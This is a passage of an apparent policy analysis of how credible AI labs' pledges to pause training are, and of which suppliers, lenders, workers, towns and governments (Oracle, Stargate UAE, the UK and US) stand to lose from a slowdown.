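None of these decisions to withhold a model required a lab to stop training or pay for idle chips, and the lab's researchers could still use the model to help build the next one. Compute contracts therefore do little to discourage labs from withholding models, and a record of cautious releases is weak evidence that a lab would stop training.

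OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 and Anthropic's six-week delay are better evidence, because they show that labs with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments will sometimes interrupt training without waiting for their rivals. But OpenAI acted after security incidents that left little doubt that something had gone wrong. A pledged pause is supposed to start earlier, when the evidence is less clear, and might have to last much longer.

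### The cost of keeping a promise and the cost of dropping it

A lab has reason to keep a pause pledge if a pause costs it less than getting out of the promise. Let K be the net cost of the pause and V the value that the lab itself places on the added safety. Let B be the price the lab would pay if others caught it breaking its word, through lost staff, customers or political trust, and let p be the chance that they would catch it. A lab can also rewrite the promise openly, at a cost of R. It will choose the cheaper way out, so it keeps the promise when

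V + min(pB, R) ≥ K.

In the earlier example, a one-year pause cost a lab $30 billion without a compute contract and $42 billion with one. Suppose the lab values the added safety at $25 billion. Breaking its promise to pause would cost it $40 billion if outsiders noticed, and they have an even chance of noticing, so the expected cost is $20 billion. Rewriting the promise would cost $10 billion, so the lab would rather rewrite it than break it. Pausing is therefore worth $35 billion to the lab, which gains $25 billion in safety and avoids the $10 billion cost of rewriting. Without the contract, the lab would keep its promise, because pausing costs only $30 billion. With the contract, it would rewrite the promise, because pausing costs $42 billion.

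Nobody has measured R, but Anthropic's experience suggests that it is low. In the two months after the February rewrite, Google and Amazon bought more of the company's shares and its revenue kept growing rapidly, though it may have lost some trust among staff and safety researchers.

The test also fits Anthropic's record on its earlier promises. Anthropic kept its promise to introduce a third level of safeguards, which it did in May 2025, but rewrote the promise that might have stopped its training for years. For the safeguards, it had to build filters against help with biological weapons and deal with complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. Anthropic says it did this at reasonable cost, and Karnofsky believes its filters would have been weaker without the policy.

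A pledge to delay training for a few weeks or months is fairly credible at Anthropic, which could easily afford it. A pledge by any of these labs to stop training for years while others continued would not be credible unless the lab would lose much more by rewriting the pledge or much less by pausing.

### Ways to make a pledge more credible

A waiting period would make pledges harder to rewrite. Anthropic has to publish a change to its policy no later than the day it takes effect, so it can weaken a promise without advance notice once the board has approved the change, after consulting the trust. If changes that weakened a promise took effect only after a year, a lab could not avoid a pause by rewriting its policy when a dangerous model appeared. None of the three labs has announced such a waiting period.

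A lab could also put money at stake, like the house buyer in Schelling's example. It might give $20 billion to an independent trustee, who would return it only if the lab kept its promise. In the example above, the lab with a contract needed an exit cost of at least $17 billion. The deposit would therefore be enough, provided the lab would also lose it for rewriting the promise. No lab is known to have made such a deposit, and shareholders would probably object to one.

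Legal enforcement is weak. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is far too little to influence a decision worth tens of billions, and a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes and explains the change. Anthropic meets these requirements through a separate compliance document. Outside reviewers can raise p by making it harder to hide that a threshold has been reached, but they cannot stop a training run, and raising p achieves little while developers can easily rewrite their pledges.

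Clearer triggers would help outsiders tell when a promise applies. Anthropic's 2023 policy had some numerical triggers, such as a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks that tested whether a model could act autonomously. The 2026 policy relies more on argument and judgment, because Anthropic found that fixed thresholds were ambiguous in practice. Karnofsky has written a private document about when Anthropic should pause alone, and may adapt it for publication. A published version would let employees and the public compare the company's later decisions with it, even if it made no binding promise.

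Karnofsky's main objection to firm promises is that a lab may commit itself to the wrong thing. A pause could be useless or even harmful by the time it is triggered, and people who think a rule is unreasonable tend to follow its letter rather than its purpose. This is a serious objection to deposits and rigid triggers, but it matters less for measures that make a pause cheaper, since they leave the lab free to decide.

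One way a lab could make its pledge to pause more credible is to set cash aside. A reserve of 8 to 15 percent of Anthropic's cash would cover its estimated needs in a one-year pause, and would keep the company from spending that money on more compute before a pause. Anthropic's published policy does not require such a reserve.

A right to suspend purchases would do more to make a pledge credible, because it would reduce the compute bill. A contract could let a lab stop its minimum payments for up to a year in exchange for a fee and a longer term. Anthropic's 90-day exit clause in the SpaceX deal has a similar effect, but no lab has disclosed a clause written for a safety pause. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has to review major contracts for consistency with the safety policy, but the policy's only example is a deployment partnership. The company could extend that review to compute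 contracts and ask, before signing each one, what it would owe if it stopped training.

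## The suppliers, lenders and workers who lose if scaling slows

A clause that let a lab suspend its payments would pass much of the cost of a pause to the lab's suppliers. Some of that cost would then reach the suppliers' lenders, the workers who build data centers and the towns that collect taxes from those centers. These groups all have a financial reason to want AI companies to keep buying compute. They may not all have political influence, though, and even influential companies often fail to get what they ask for.

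Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the AI build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.63 percent of American GDP a year, a larger share than railroads, highways or telecommunications took in their booms. Most of that spending is still to come, so builders and suppliers could lose a great deal of future work in a slowdown even if the labs honored every existing contract.

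### Which suppliers depend most on the labs

Oracle depends heavily on OpenAI. In June 2026, Bank of America analysts attributed more than half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog to OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a critical analysis of Oracle's credit rating, puts the share at about 45 percent of a backlog that had grown to $664 billion. The lower estimate matches OpenAI's reported $300 billion contract with Oracle. The higher one implies more than $319 billion, so the analysts may have included other business with OpenAI.

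The table compares Oracle with other suppliers. The Microsoft and CoreWeave figures come from the companies' own disclosures, Broadcom's from Cape Fear Advisors and Nvidia's from the news agency Xinhua. The Amazon figure spreads OpenAI's $138 billion over eight years and Anthropic's $110 billion over ten.

| Supplier | Customer | Share of the supplier's business |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | OpenAI | 45% to more than 50% of backlog |
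| Microsoft | OpenAI | about 45% of commercial backlog (Jan 2026) |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI | about 40% of backlog (Sept 2025) |
| Broadcom | Anthropic | about 39% of a year's revenue |
| Amazon | OpenAI and Anthropic | about 4% of a year's revenue |
| Nvidia | All data centers | about 93% of revenue (latest quarter) |

Microsoft and Oracle rely on OpenAI for a similar share of their backlogs, but Microsoft could absorb the loss much more easily because it earns large profits from other software and has the highest possible credit rating. Nvidia's figure covers all its data center customers, most of whom would keep buying chips if a few labs paused.

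Small suppliers can have even more to lose. TensorWave's 457-megawatt contract with OpenAI is its largest deployment so far, according to Dina. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $23 billion to build, roughly 65 times the $350 million TensorWave raised from investors in June. If OpenAI stopped paying, TensorWave would have little money of its own to cover its bills while it looked for another tenant.

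SoftBank owns a large stake in OpenAI and borrowed $40 billion in March 2026, mainly to buy more OpenAI shares. Its subsidiary SB Energy also needs OpenAI's rent to pay for the 8-gigawatt campus in Ohio. A slowdown could therefore reduce the value of SoftBank's stake in OpenAI and its data center income at the same time.

### Banks, bondholders and private lenders

The Federal Reserve's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* examined this kind of borrowing at seven companies, which *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists as Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. They had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, and had more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees (promises that equipment will still be worth a certain amount at a later date). Michael Barr,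 a Fed governor, expected the companies' ordinary debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year, which is little more than a quarter of these other obligations.

That comparison exaggerates the burden, because the Fed counted a payment due in 15 years at its full value. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a company could cover a $1 billion payment in 15 years by setting aside $481 million today. The guarantees may also cost nothing. Suppose a chipmaker guarantees that chips bought for $10 billion will be worth at least $3 billion after four years. It pays $2 billion if they sell for $1 billion, and nothing if they sell for $3 billion or more. A long slowdown could make such payments more likely by reducing demand for used chips.

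Data-center developers borrow for construction against long leases signed by large technology companies. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of this debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the sector, including loans to technology giants and utilities that would probably survive a slowdown. The six largest banks alone have more than $15 trillion of assets, so even losing a tenth of that exposure would cost less than 1 percent of their assets.

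Ordinary investors have a growing stake too. In 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times the total for all of 2023. This debt made up about 31 percent of new investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. Many people with a pension or a broad bond fund now own some of it. They could lose money in a slowdown, but few chose to invest in AI, and they have no organization to lobby on their behalf.

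Nvidia has also brought more lenders into the business. In August it lined up half a dozen financial firms, including Blackstone, Apollo and Goldman Sachs, to finance $500 billion of AI infrastructure purchases, according to Campbell's *Filling In the Gaps in Nvidia's $500 Billion Financing Pitch*.

Slower scaling hurts lenders only if their borrowers stop paying. If a lab paused training and continued to pay rent from its sales, the holder of a data-center bond would lose nothing. A shareholder in the same project might lose heavily, because share prices depend on expected growth. In the Fed's survey of 23 market contacts in September and October, 87 percent named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50 percent in the spring. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), respondents worried about uncertain returns on AI spending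 and a fall in AI shares.

### How Oracle is paying for OpenAI's data centers

Oracle has to build most of the capacity before OpenAI pays for it. In June 2025, Oracle told investors that one new cloud contract would bring in more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 fiscal year, but it did not name the customer (Cape Fear Advisors, *Oracle, Adding It Up*). People who spoke to The Wall Street Journal later put OpenAI's deal at $300 billion over five years (DIGITIMES, *Oracle's AI cloud deal with OpenAI drives surge in obligations*). At an average of $60 billion a year, OpenAI's payments would equal two-thirds of the $90 billion that Oracle (2026) expects from all its customers in the fiscal year ending in May 2027.

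In the three months to August 2026, Oracle spent $28.5 billion on buildings and equipment, $5.4 billion more than the cash its operations brought in. EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026) shows that $11.4 billion of Oracle's operating cash came from customers' prepayments. Without the prepayments, the gap would have been $16.8 billion.

Oracle has filled the gap from several sources. The table covers its whole business because Oracle does not publish separate accounts for the OpenAI contract.

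| Source of funds or capacity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Notes and other borrowings, August 2026 | $125.3bn |
| New shares sold in the summer of 2026 | $20bn |
| Further debt and shares sold in November 2026 | $20bn |
| Hardware that customers had prepaid or supplied by June 2026 | $75bn |
| Future rent on leases that had not begun, August 2026 | $288bn |

The two $20 billion sales add up to the roughly $40 billion that Oracle planned to raise in the fiscal year. Customers who prepay for chips, or supply their own, take on part of the risk and reduce what Oracle must borrow. Oracle said in early 2026 that these arrangements accounted for most of the recent growth in its backlog. OpenAI had signed its largest contract several months earlier, so Oracle may be financing more of the hardware for OpenAI than for newer customers.

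Investors have grown worried about Oracle's debt. In July the rating agency S&P cut its credit rating to one notch above junk. By November the price of insuring Oracle's debt against default was about 3 percent a year, up from less than 0.6 percent a year earlier. If lenders would recover 40 percent of their money after a default, that price implies a yearly default risk of roughly

0.03 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.05,

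or 5 percent. The actual risk is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk.

Dubitsky thinks the rating is still six notches too high and calls Oracle's balance sheet “constructed to fail”. He also points to reports that an $18 billion loan for an Oracle data center in New Mexico was trading at 90 cents on the dollar. However, Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue more than doubled in a year, and its rental income should rise as new data centers open. The disagreement is largely about whether OpenAI will be able to pay for them.

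On November 20, Oracle announced that it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reproduces the statement, which also called any further credit talks with suppliers “just additional options”. Oracle said that its Abilene campus was nearly complete and that the next one had full permits. The funding includes vendor financing, so Oracle's suppliers also have an interest in the project's success.

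"Fully funded" means that Oracle expects to have enough money to build the data centers, not that OpenAI has enough to rent them. OpenAI's own forecast depends on raising hundreds of billions of dollars. Oracle does not expect its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, to turn positive until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow* that in October Oracle capped new borrowing at $20 billion. If something went wrong before its free cash flow turned positive, Oracle might have to exceed that cap or slow construction.

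### What would happen if OpenAI took less capacity

Under a take-or-pay contract, Oracle would lose nothing as long as OpenAI kept paying, but it would lose revenue if OpenAI ran out of money or negotiated a smaller contract. Oracle is aiming for more than $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029. Suppose it would generate exactly that much with OpenAI paying $60 billion that year, and that its costs would stay the same if OpenAI took less. The table shows the result if Oracle rented the unwanted capacity to others at 70 or 30 percent of OpenAI's price.

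| OpenAI's reduction | New tenants pay 70% | New tenants pay 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One-third less ($20bn) | $24bn | $16bn |
| Everything ($60bn) | $12bn | −$12bn |

Oracle could therefore withstand a moderate reduction, or even the loss of OpenAI, as long as other companies still wanted the chips. Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, told analysts in December 2025 that Oracle could move capacity from one customer to another within hours. But it would first need to find another customer, which would be hardest if several labs cut back at the same time.

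In late 2025 Oracle disclosed that its future data-center leases would last 15 to 19 years, while its contract with OpenAI is for five. If the $288 billion of leases last 17 years on average, the rent is about $17 billion a year, and much of it falls due after OpenAI's contract ends. Oracle therefore needs OpenAI to renew, or other tenants to take over, well into the 2040s. That gives it a strong interest in lasting demand for compute, though that demand could come from tenants who only run existing models.

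### Utilities, construction workers and towns

Utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, so they benefit from new power plants and lines for data centers. Data centers bought about a quarter of the electricity that Dominion Energy sold in Virginia in 2024. If they used much less than expected, the utility's other customers might have to pay for unneeded equipment. In 2025, Ohio's regulator addressed this risk by requiring new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve. Requests for power there then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many of the earlier plans were speculative.

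Construction workers would feel a slowdown sooner than data-center staff. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that up to 1,500 people work on a typical data center at the peak of construction, but only about 50 work there once it opens. Halting new sites while keeping existing ones running would therefore end a great deal of building work but few permanent jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that data centers have raised construction employment 319,000 above its usual trend, according to Fortune. That is roughly 4 percent of American construction jobs, though the share is probably higher in skilled trades such as electrical work.

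Local governments' dependence on these taxes varies widely. The Virginia auditors found that data centers supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in five established markets. Loudoun County, which had the highest share, taxes computer equipment, and the taxable value of each machine falls as it ages, so the county would lose revenue if companies stopped replacing old machines. Towns that offer large tax breaks have less to lose. Abilene, for example, agreed to waive 85 percent of the property tax on the first Stargate campus.

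### What the industry has lobbied for

Most of the industry's known political spending has concerned state laws and export rules. Leading the Future, a network of political groups launched in August 2025, said it raised $125 million that year. Among its biggest backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. It wants one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored an AI safety bill. The founding donors it named did not include any of the large compute suppliers.

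Other AI companies have also funded political campaigns. The New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections in 2026 to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Despite owing hundreds of billions of dollars for compute, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

Lobbying has brought mixed results. In 2025 lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, the Financial Times reported, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an order telling federal officials to challenge some state laws in court, which is a weaker measure than a ban by Congress.

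Nvidia had more success with export rules. It spent $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and several times as much in 2025, when it opposed a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Congress left that proposal out of its annual defense bill, and Trump allowed Nvidia to sell more powerful chips to China. Trump had reasons of his own, so the outcome does not show how much the lobbying mattered. Amazon and Microsoft had supported the proposal Nvidia opposed, which would have given them earlier access to scarce chips. Compute suppliers can therefore want different policies even when they all profit from scaling.

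### Whether suppliers have opposed a slowdown itself

Few compute suppliers have clearly campaigned against a pause in training. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, came close in January, when he complained that constant predictions of disaster were scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. But he was criticizing a public mood, not a specific plan to slow down.

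Investors have opposed a slowdown more directly. Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in a 2023 manifesto that any deceleration of AI would lead to deaths. When Leading the Future began, its leaders told The Wall Street Journal that it would counter people who wanted to slow AI deployment. But its main policy goal was to prevent a patchwork of state laws, so its spending is only indirect evidence of a campaign against a pause.

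Suppliers had little reason to fight a pause before 2026, because no leading lab was asking for one. They also have reasons to stay quiet now. Some of the largest suppliers train frontier models themselves, and attacking the labs' safety proposals would mean attacking their best customers. The Trump administration has already rejected the labs' request for an antitrust exemption, so suppliers who dislike the idea can leave the opposition to others. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a slowdown.

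Some suppliers have publicly supported safety measures. Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to use outside testing “where appropriate” and to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A supplier can keep those promises without selling less compute.

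### What voters did in November

In November 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. The promise of jobs and tax revenue was not enough to win a majority in the places that voted against data centers.

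AI industry groups also did poorly in that month's elections, while groups that favor AI safety did well, according to an analysis by the news site Transformer. The results suggest that a large financial stake and campaign budget do not guarantee political support for scaling. They do not prove that industry money never matters, because the analysis found little sign that AI had decided races outside some local contests.

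The votes could still slow scaling, even though few people cast them for that purpose. A developer that loses one site can look for another, but the search takes time and the new site may have a weaker grid connection. If many more places adopt restrictions, labs may receive their compute later than planned, which could limit growth in computing capacity without any lab deciding to pause.

### Who could gain from a slower build-out

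Companies that already have working data centers could profit if local restrictions kept new ones from opening, because demand would outgrow supply and rents would rise. Suppose a cloud company rents out one gigawatt of capacity for $12 billion a year and had hoped to add 0.1 gigawatts. If restrictions stop the expansion but raise rents by 20 percent, its annual revenue rises to $14.4 billion, compared with $13.2 billion if it had expanded at the old rents. A pause in training would be less attractive to the same company because it would also reduce demand.

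Existing lenders could benefit too. When chipmakers release better chips every year, the older ones that secure many loans lose value quickly. A slower pace would help those chips hold their value, provided customers still wanted to use them. New borrowing also adds to existing lenders' risk, so Oracle's bondholders may welcome its cap on borrowing, even though the cap leaves the company less money to expand.

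If a slowdown helped older chips keep their value, Nvidia would be less likely to have to pay out on any guarantees of their resale price, but it would also sell fewer new chips. New sales matter far more to its profits, so it would probably lose from a long slowdown. Equipment makers with several years of orders, such as gas turbine makers, could get through a short slowdown by delivering to other customers on their waiting lists.

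Oracle could benefit from a modest delay if OpenAI asked for it early enough. If Oracle had not yet ordered the chips, it could postpone the purchase, borrow less and buy a newer generation later. Once the chips had arrived, it would have to pay for idle equipment or quickly find another customer. Rent on finished buildings would be due either way, so Oracle would also need its landlords to accept a later start.

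## Governments that have tied national plans to AI infrastructure

A slower build-out could embarrass a government even if it suited Oracle. Ministers have presented new data centers as proof that their countries will keep up in AI, and some have offered land, power or diplomatic favors to get them. If they later supported a slowdown, they would have to explain the unfinished sites and might lose other investment that came with the projects. How much this would deter them depends on what they and the companies promised.

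### OpenAI's offer to governments

In May 2025 OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, which offered to help governments build data centers at home, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services, and raise money for start-ups (OpenAI, 2025). Its first goal was ten projects. OpenAI and the governments would share the cost of the local projects, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate. According to an OpenAI security paper, this investment would expand Stargate in the United States.

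George Osborne, a former British finance minister, now runs the program. RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life* reported that he was pitching it to officials at Davos in January 2026. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* predicts that countries that seize the opportunity will be ahead economically and socially. A minister who had repeated that prediction in public would find it awkward to support a slowdown, even if no contract stood in the way.

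The table covers five national projects. The entries for Norway, South Korea and India come from the companies' announcements.

| Country | Announced | Plan | Who pays to build | What binds OpenAI | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | May 2025 | 1 GW, on a planned 5 GW campus | G42 leads construction; split undisclosed | Terms unpublished | First 200 MW due by year's end |
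| Norway | July 2025 | 230 MW, perhaps 520 MW | Nscale and Aker | Terms unpublished | Microsoft has signed for capacity there |
| United Kingdom | Sept 2025 | 8,000 GPUs, perhaps 31,000 | Nscale | Nothing known | On hold since April |
| South Korea | Oct 2025 | Data centers and memory chips | Undisclosed | Memorandum and letters of intent | No operating site announced |
| India | Feb 2026 | 100 MW, perhaps 1 GW | Tata Consultancy Services and investors | Terms unpublished | No operating site announced |

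### Partnerships with little to break

OpenAI left the British project before buying anything. It had signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in July 2025, but such documents normally create no legal duties. Two months later, OpenAI said only, in *Introducing Stargate UK*, that it would “explore offtake”, meaning it would consider buying capacity from the British data-center company Nscale. OpenAI planned to use the capacity to run its models inside Britain for public services, banks and national security work.

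In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK and said it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) links the decision to spending cuts before a planned share sale. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* names copyright as a particular regulatory concern. Neither side has disclosed any payment to the other.

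Britain lost another large tenant in October, when Microsoft left Nscale's £2 billion data center in Loughton, near London. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the site may not get grid power until the 2030s, though Nscale still intends to build it. The British government has therefore already suffered some of the embarrassment that a slowdown might bring, for purely commercial reasons. It could blame those losses on high energy costs or the companies, but voters and investors would blame the government for a slowdown it ordered itself.

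In Norway, Nscale and the industrial group Aker planned a site near Narvik and committed about $1 billion to its first phase. OpenAI called itself an initial customer and hoped to have 100,000 Nvidia chips there by the end of 2026, but it published no minimum purchase. Microsoft made a firmer commitment in September 2025, agreeing to pay about $6.2 billion over five years for capacity at Narvik, so the site would still have a tenant if OpenAI stopped buying compute.

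India's government has offered tax relief rather than committing to buy compute. Its February 2026 budget gave foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell abroad from Indian data centers. That month, OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of Tata Consultancy Services' data-center business. If AI development slowed, India might end up with fewer data centers than it hoped for, but the government would lose no money on tax breaks that companies didn't use.

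South Korea has more to lose from an AI slowdown elsewhere than from losing a local data center. Samsung and SK signed letters of intent to supply Stargate with memory chips, and OpenAI gave a target of 900,000 wafers a month. Semiconductors made up about a quarter of the country's exports in 2025. If labs everywhere bought fewer servers, Korean chipmakers would sell less memory even if OpenAI built a data center in Korea.

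### The Emirati bargain

The Emirati project is much larger, and the U.S. and Emirati governments negotiated its terms. President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), its compute is reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is building the campus.

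Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of a larger planned AI campus. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners and says the UAE will also invest in Stargate's American sites. The cluster will cost about $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The partners have not published how they will divide that cost or how much capacity OpenAI must pay for.

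Construction of Stargate UAE appears to be running late. The first 200 megawatts were due in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). In November 2026, a press release carried by IT Business Net still described them as due that year (*Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country*, 2026).

War has changed the plans for Stargate UAE beyond its first phase. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources expect the first phase to continue with better protection, while the remaining capacity will probably be spread across several sites around the country, perhaps partly underground. G42 says work is going as planned.

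The United Arab Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In exchange, it could buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. The pledge averages $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the country's annual output, so it may be partly aspirational. An Emirati minister said in July 2026 that the investment was ahead of schedule.

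Washington has released the chips in steps. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reported that Washington issued the first licenses in autumn 2025, after the Emirates made concrete plans to invest a matching amount. Those chips were for American companies' data centers. In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 itself could buy the equivalent of 35,000 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* cites the Emirati ambassador as saying that the first shipment under the agreement arrived in May 2026.

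In July 2026, a US rule removed the export license requirement for shipments to the UAE for Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) includes OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon in the eight, but not Anthropic. Every end user of a shipment must have approval (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, 2026). The permission for G42 and Core42 ends on April 6, 2027, unless they become American companies or receive a new approval. G42's executives have discussed selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

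This arrangement binds the Emirates more tightly than the United States. The Commerce Department issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment, as export law allows, and could reverse it just as quickly. If each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, a full year's quota would use one gigawatt, so filling the whole campus would take about five years of shipments. Washington could slow the project at any point by approving fewer chips.

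### Who would lose if the Emirati project stopped

A pause in training would cost the Emirates less than the size of the campus suggests. The two governments described it as a hub for serving the nearly half of humanity that lives within 3,200 kilometers of it. That work is mostly inference, and the first gigawatt of capacity could still be used to run existing models.

A halt to chip shipments or construction would do much more damage. G42 would have planned power and buildings for tenants who could not install machines. The full campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the UAE now uses (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), so a halt would also force power companies to change their plans. The country would also lose part of its strategy for a future with less oil. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants the UAE to export intelligence rather than energy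 (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*).

American companies would share the loss. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, 500,000 chips a year would bring Nvidia $20 billion. A dispute with Abu Dhabi during a pause could also deprive OpenAI of capital as well as compute, when it already expects to need large amounts of outside money. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that Gulf funds were discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

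The American government would lose influence too. Soliman (2026) argues in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* that clear export standards encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese. If Washington stopped shipments for safety reasons, some partners might turn to Huawei, although China makes far fewer advanced chips and might have joined the slowdown itself.

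### The White House and Stargate

Trump introduced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The project's planned $500 billion was to come from private investors, including MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. The government put in no money, but Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help the project get electricity.

Since then, federal help has mostly consisted of land and faster permits. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centers and to make federal sites available. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI projects, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. This support gives officials a political stake in the projects, but the Treasury would not have to pay if a lab stopped using them.

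In November 2025, OpenAI briefly seemed to want a government loan guarantee. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could make chips cheaper to finance and let companies borrow a larger share of the cost. Friar withdrew the remark within hours and said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the federal government would not bail out AI companies, because others would replace any lab that failed.

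Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed guarantees for American chip factories. Critics pointed to a letter from ten days earlier in which OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. Applied to the full $50 billion cost of a gigawatt of capacity, such a credit would be worth $17.5 billion. Taxpayers would bear that cost whether or not the lab ever paused development, whereas a guarantee costs them most when a borrower fails.

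### How a guarantee would shift the cost of a pause

Suppose a developer borrows $20 billion to build a data center for a lab. The lab pauses AI development, runs out of money and stops paying rent, and the lenders can sell the site for only $8 billion. The lenders lose $12 billion, unless the government fully guaranteed the loan, in which case taxpayers bear that loss.

The risk would affect the government's decision about a pause before any default occurred. In the earlier example, a pause raised a lab's chance of default from 5 to 25 percent. The expected cost to taxpayers would rise from $0.6 billion (5 percent of $12 billion) to $3 billion (25 percent). A government deciding whether to order a pause would have to count the additional $2.4 billion as a cost of doing so. The guarantee would also encourage more building. If it cut the interest rate from 8 to 5 percent, the developer would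 save $600 million a year.

A guarantee could also make a pause easier in some respects. Lenders would have little reason to resist a pause, because the government would repay them. Officials could refuse to guarantee any loan unless the contracts let a lab suspend its payments during a safety pause, or unless the lab accepted inspections. They would have to insist on these conditions before the loan was signed, because they would have less to offer afterward.

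Voters may punish even a small loss. In 2009 the Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt two years later. The loss was tiny in a federal budget of more than $3 trillion, but opponents of the Obama administration cited it for years as an example of waste. A president whose decision caused a much larger default could expect stronger criticism.

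### Whether partnerships tie governments' hands

Companies have the most influence over a government before they build anything. Raymond Vernon described this pattern for mines and oil fields in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and economists now call it the obsolescing bargain. A host country offers generous terms to attract a foreign company. Once the company has sunk its money into the site, it cannot easily leave, so the host can demand more.

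Data centers fit the pattern only partly. The buildings and power lines cannot move, but the host needs the company to keep replacing the chips. A government that wants a second phase also has reason to treat the first one well. A company can use that hope. In its statement on Britain, OpenAI offered to return if regulation and energy costs improved.

Britain's wish for investment has not kept its government quiet about the dangers of AI, though this is a mild test of whether such pressure works. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

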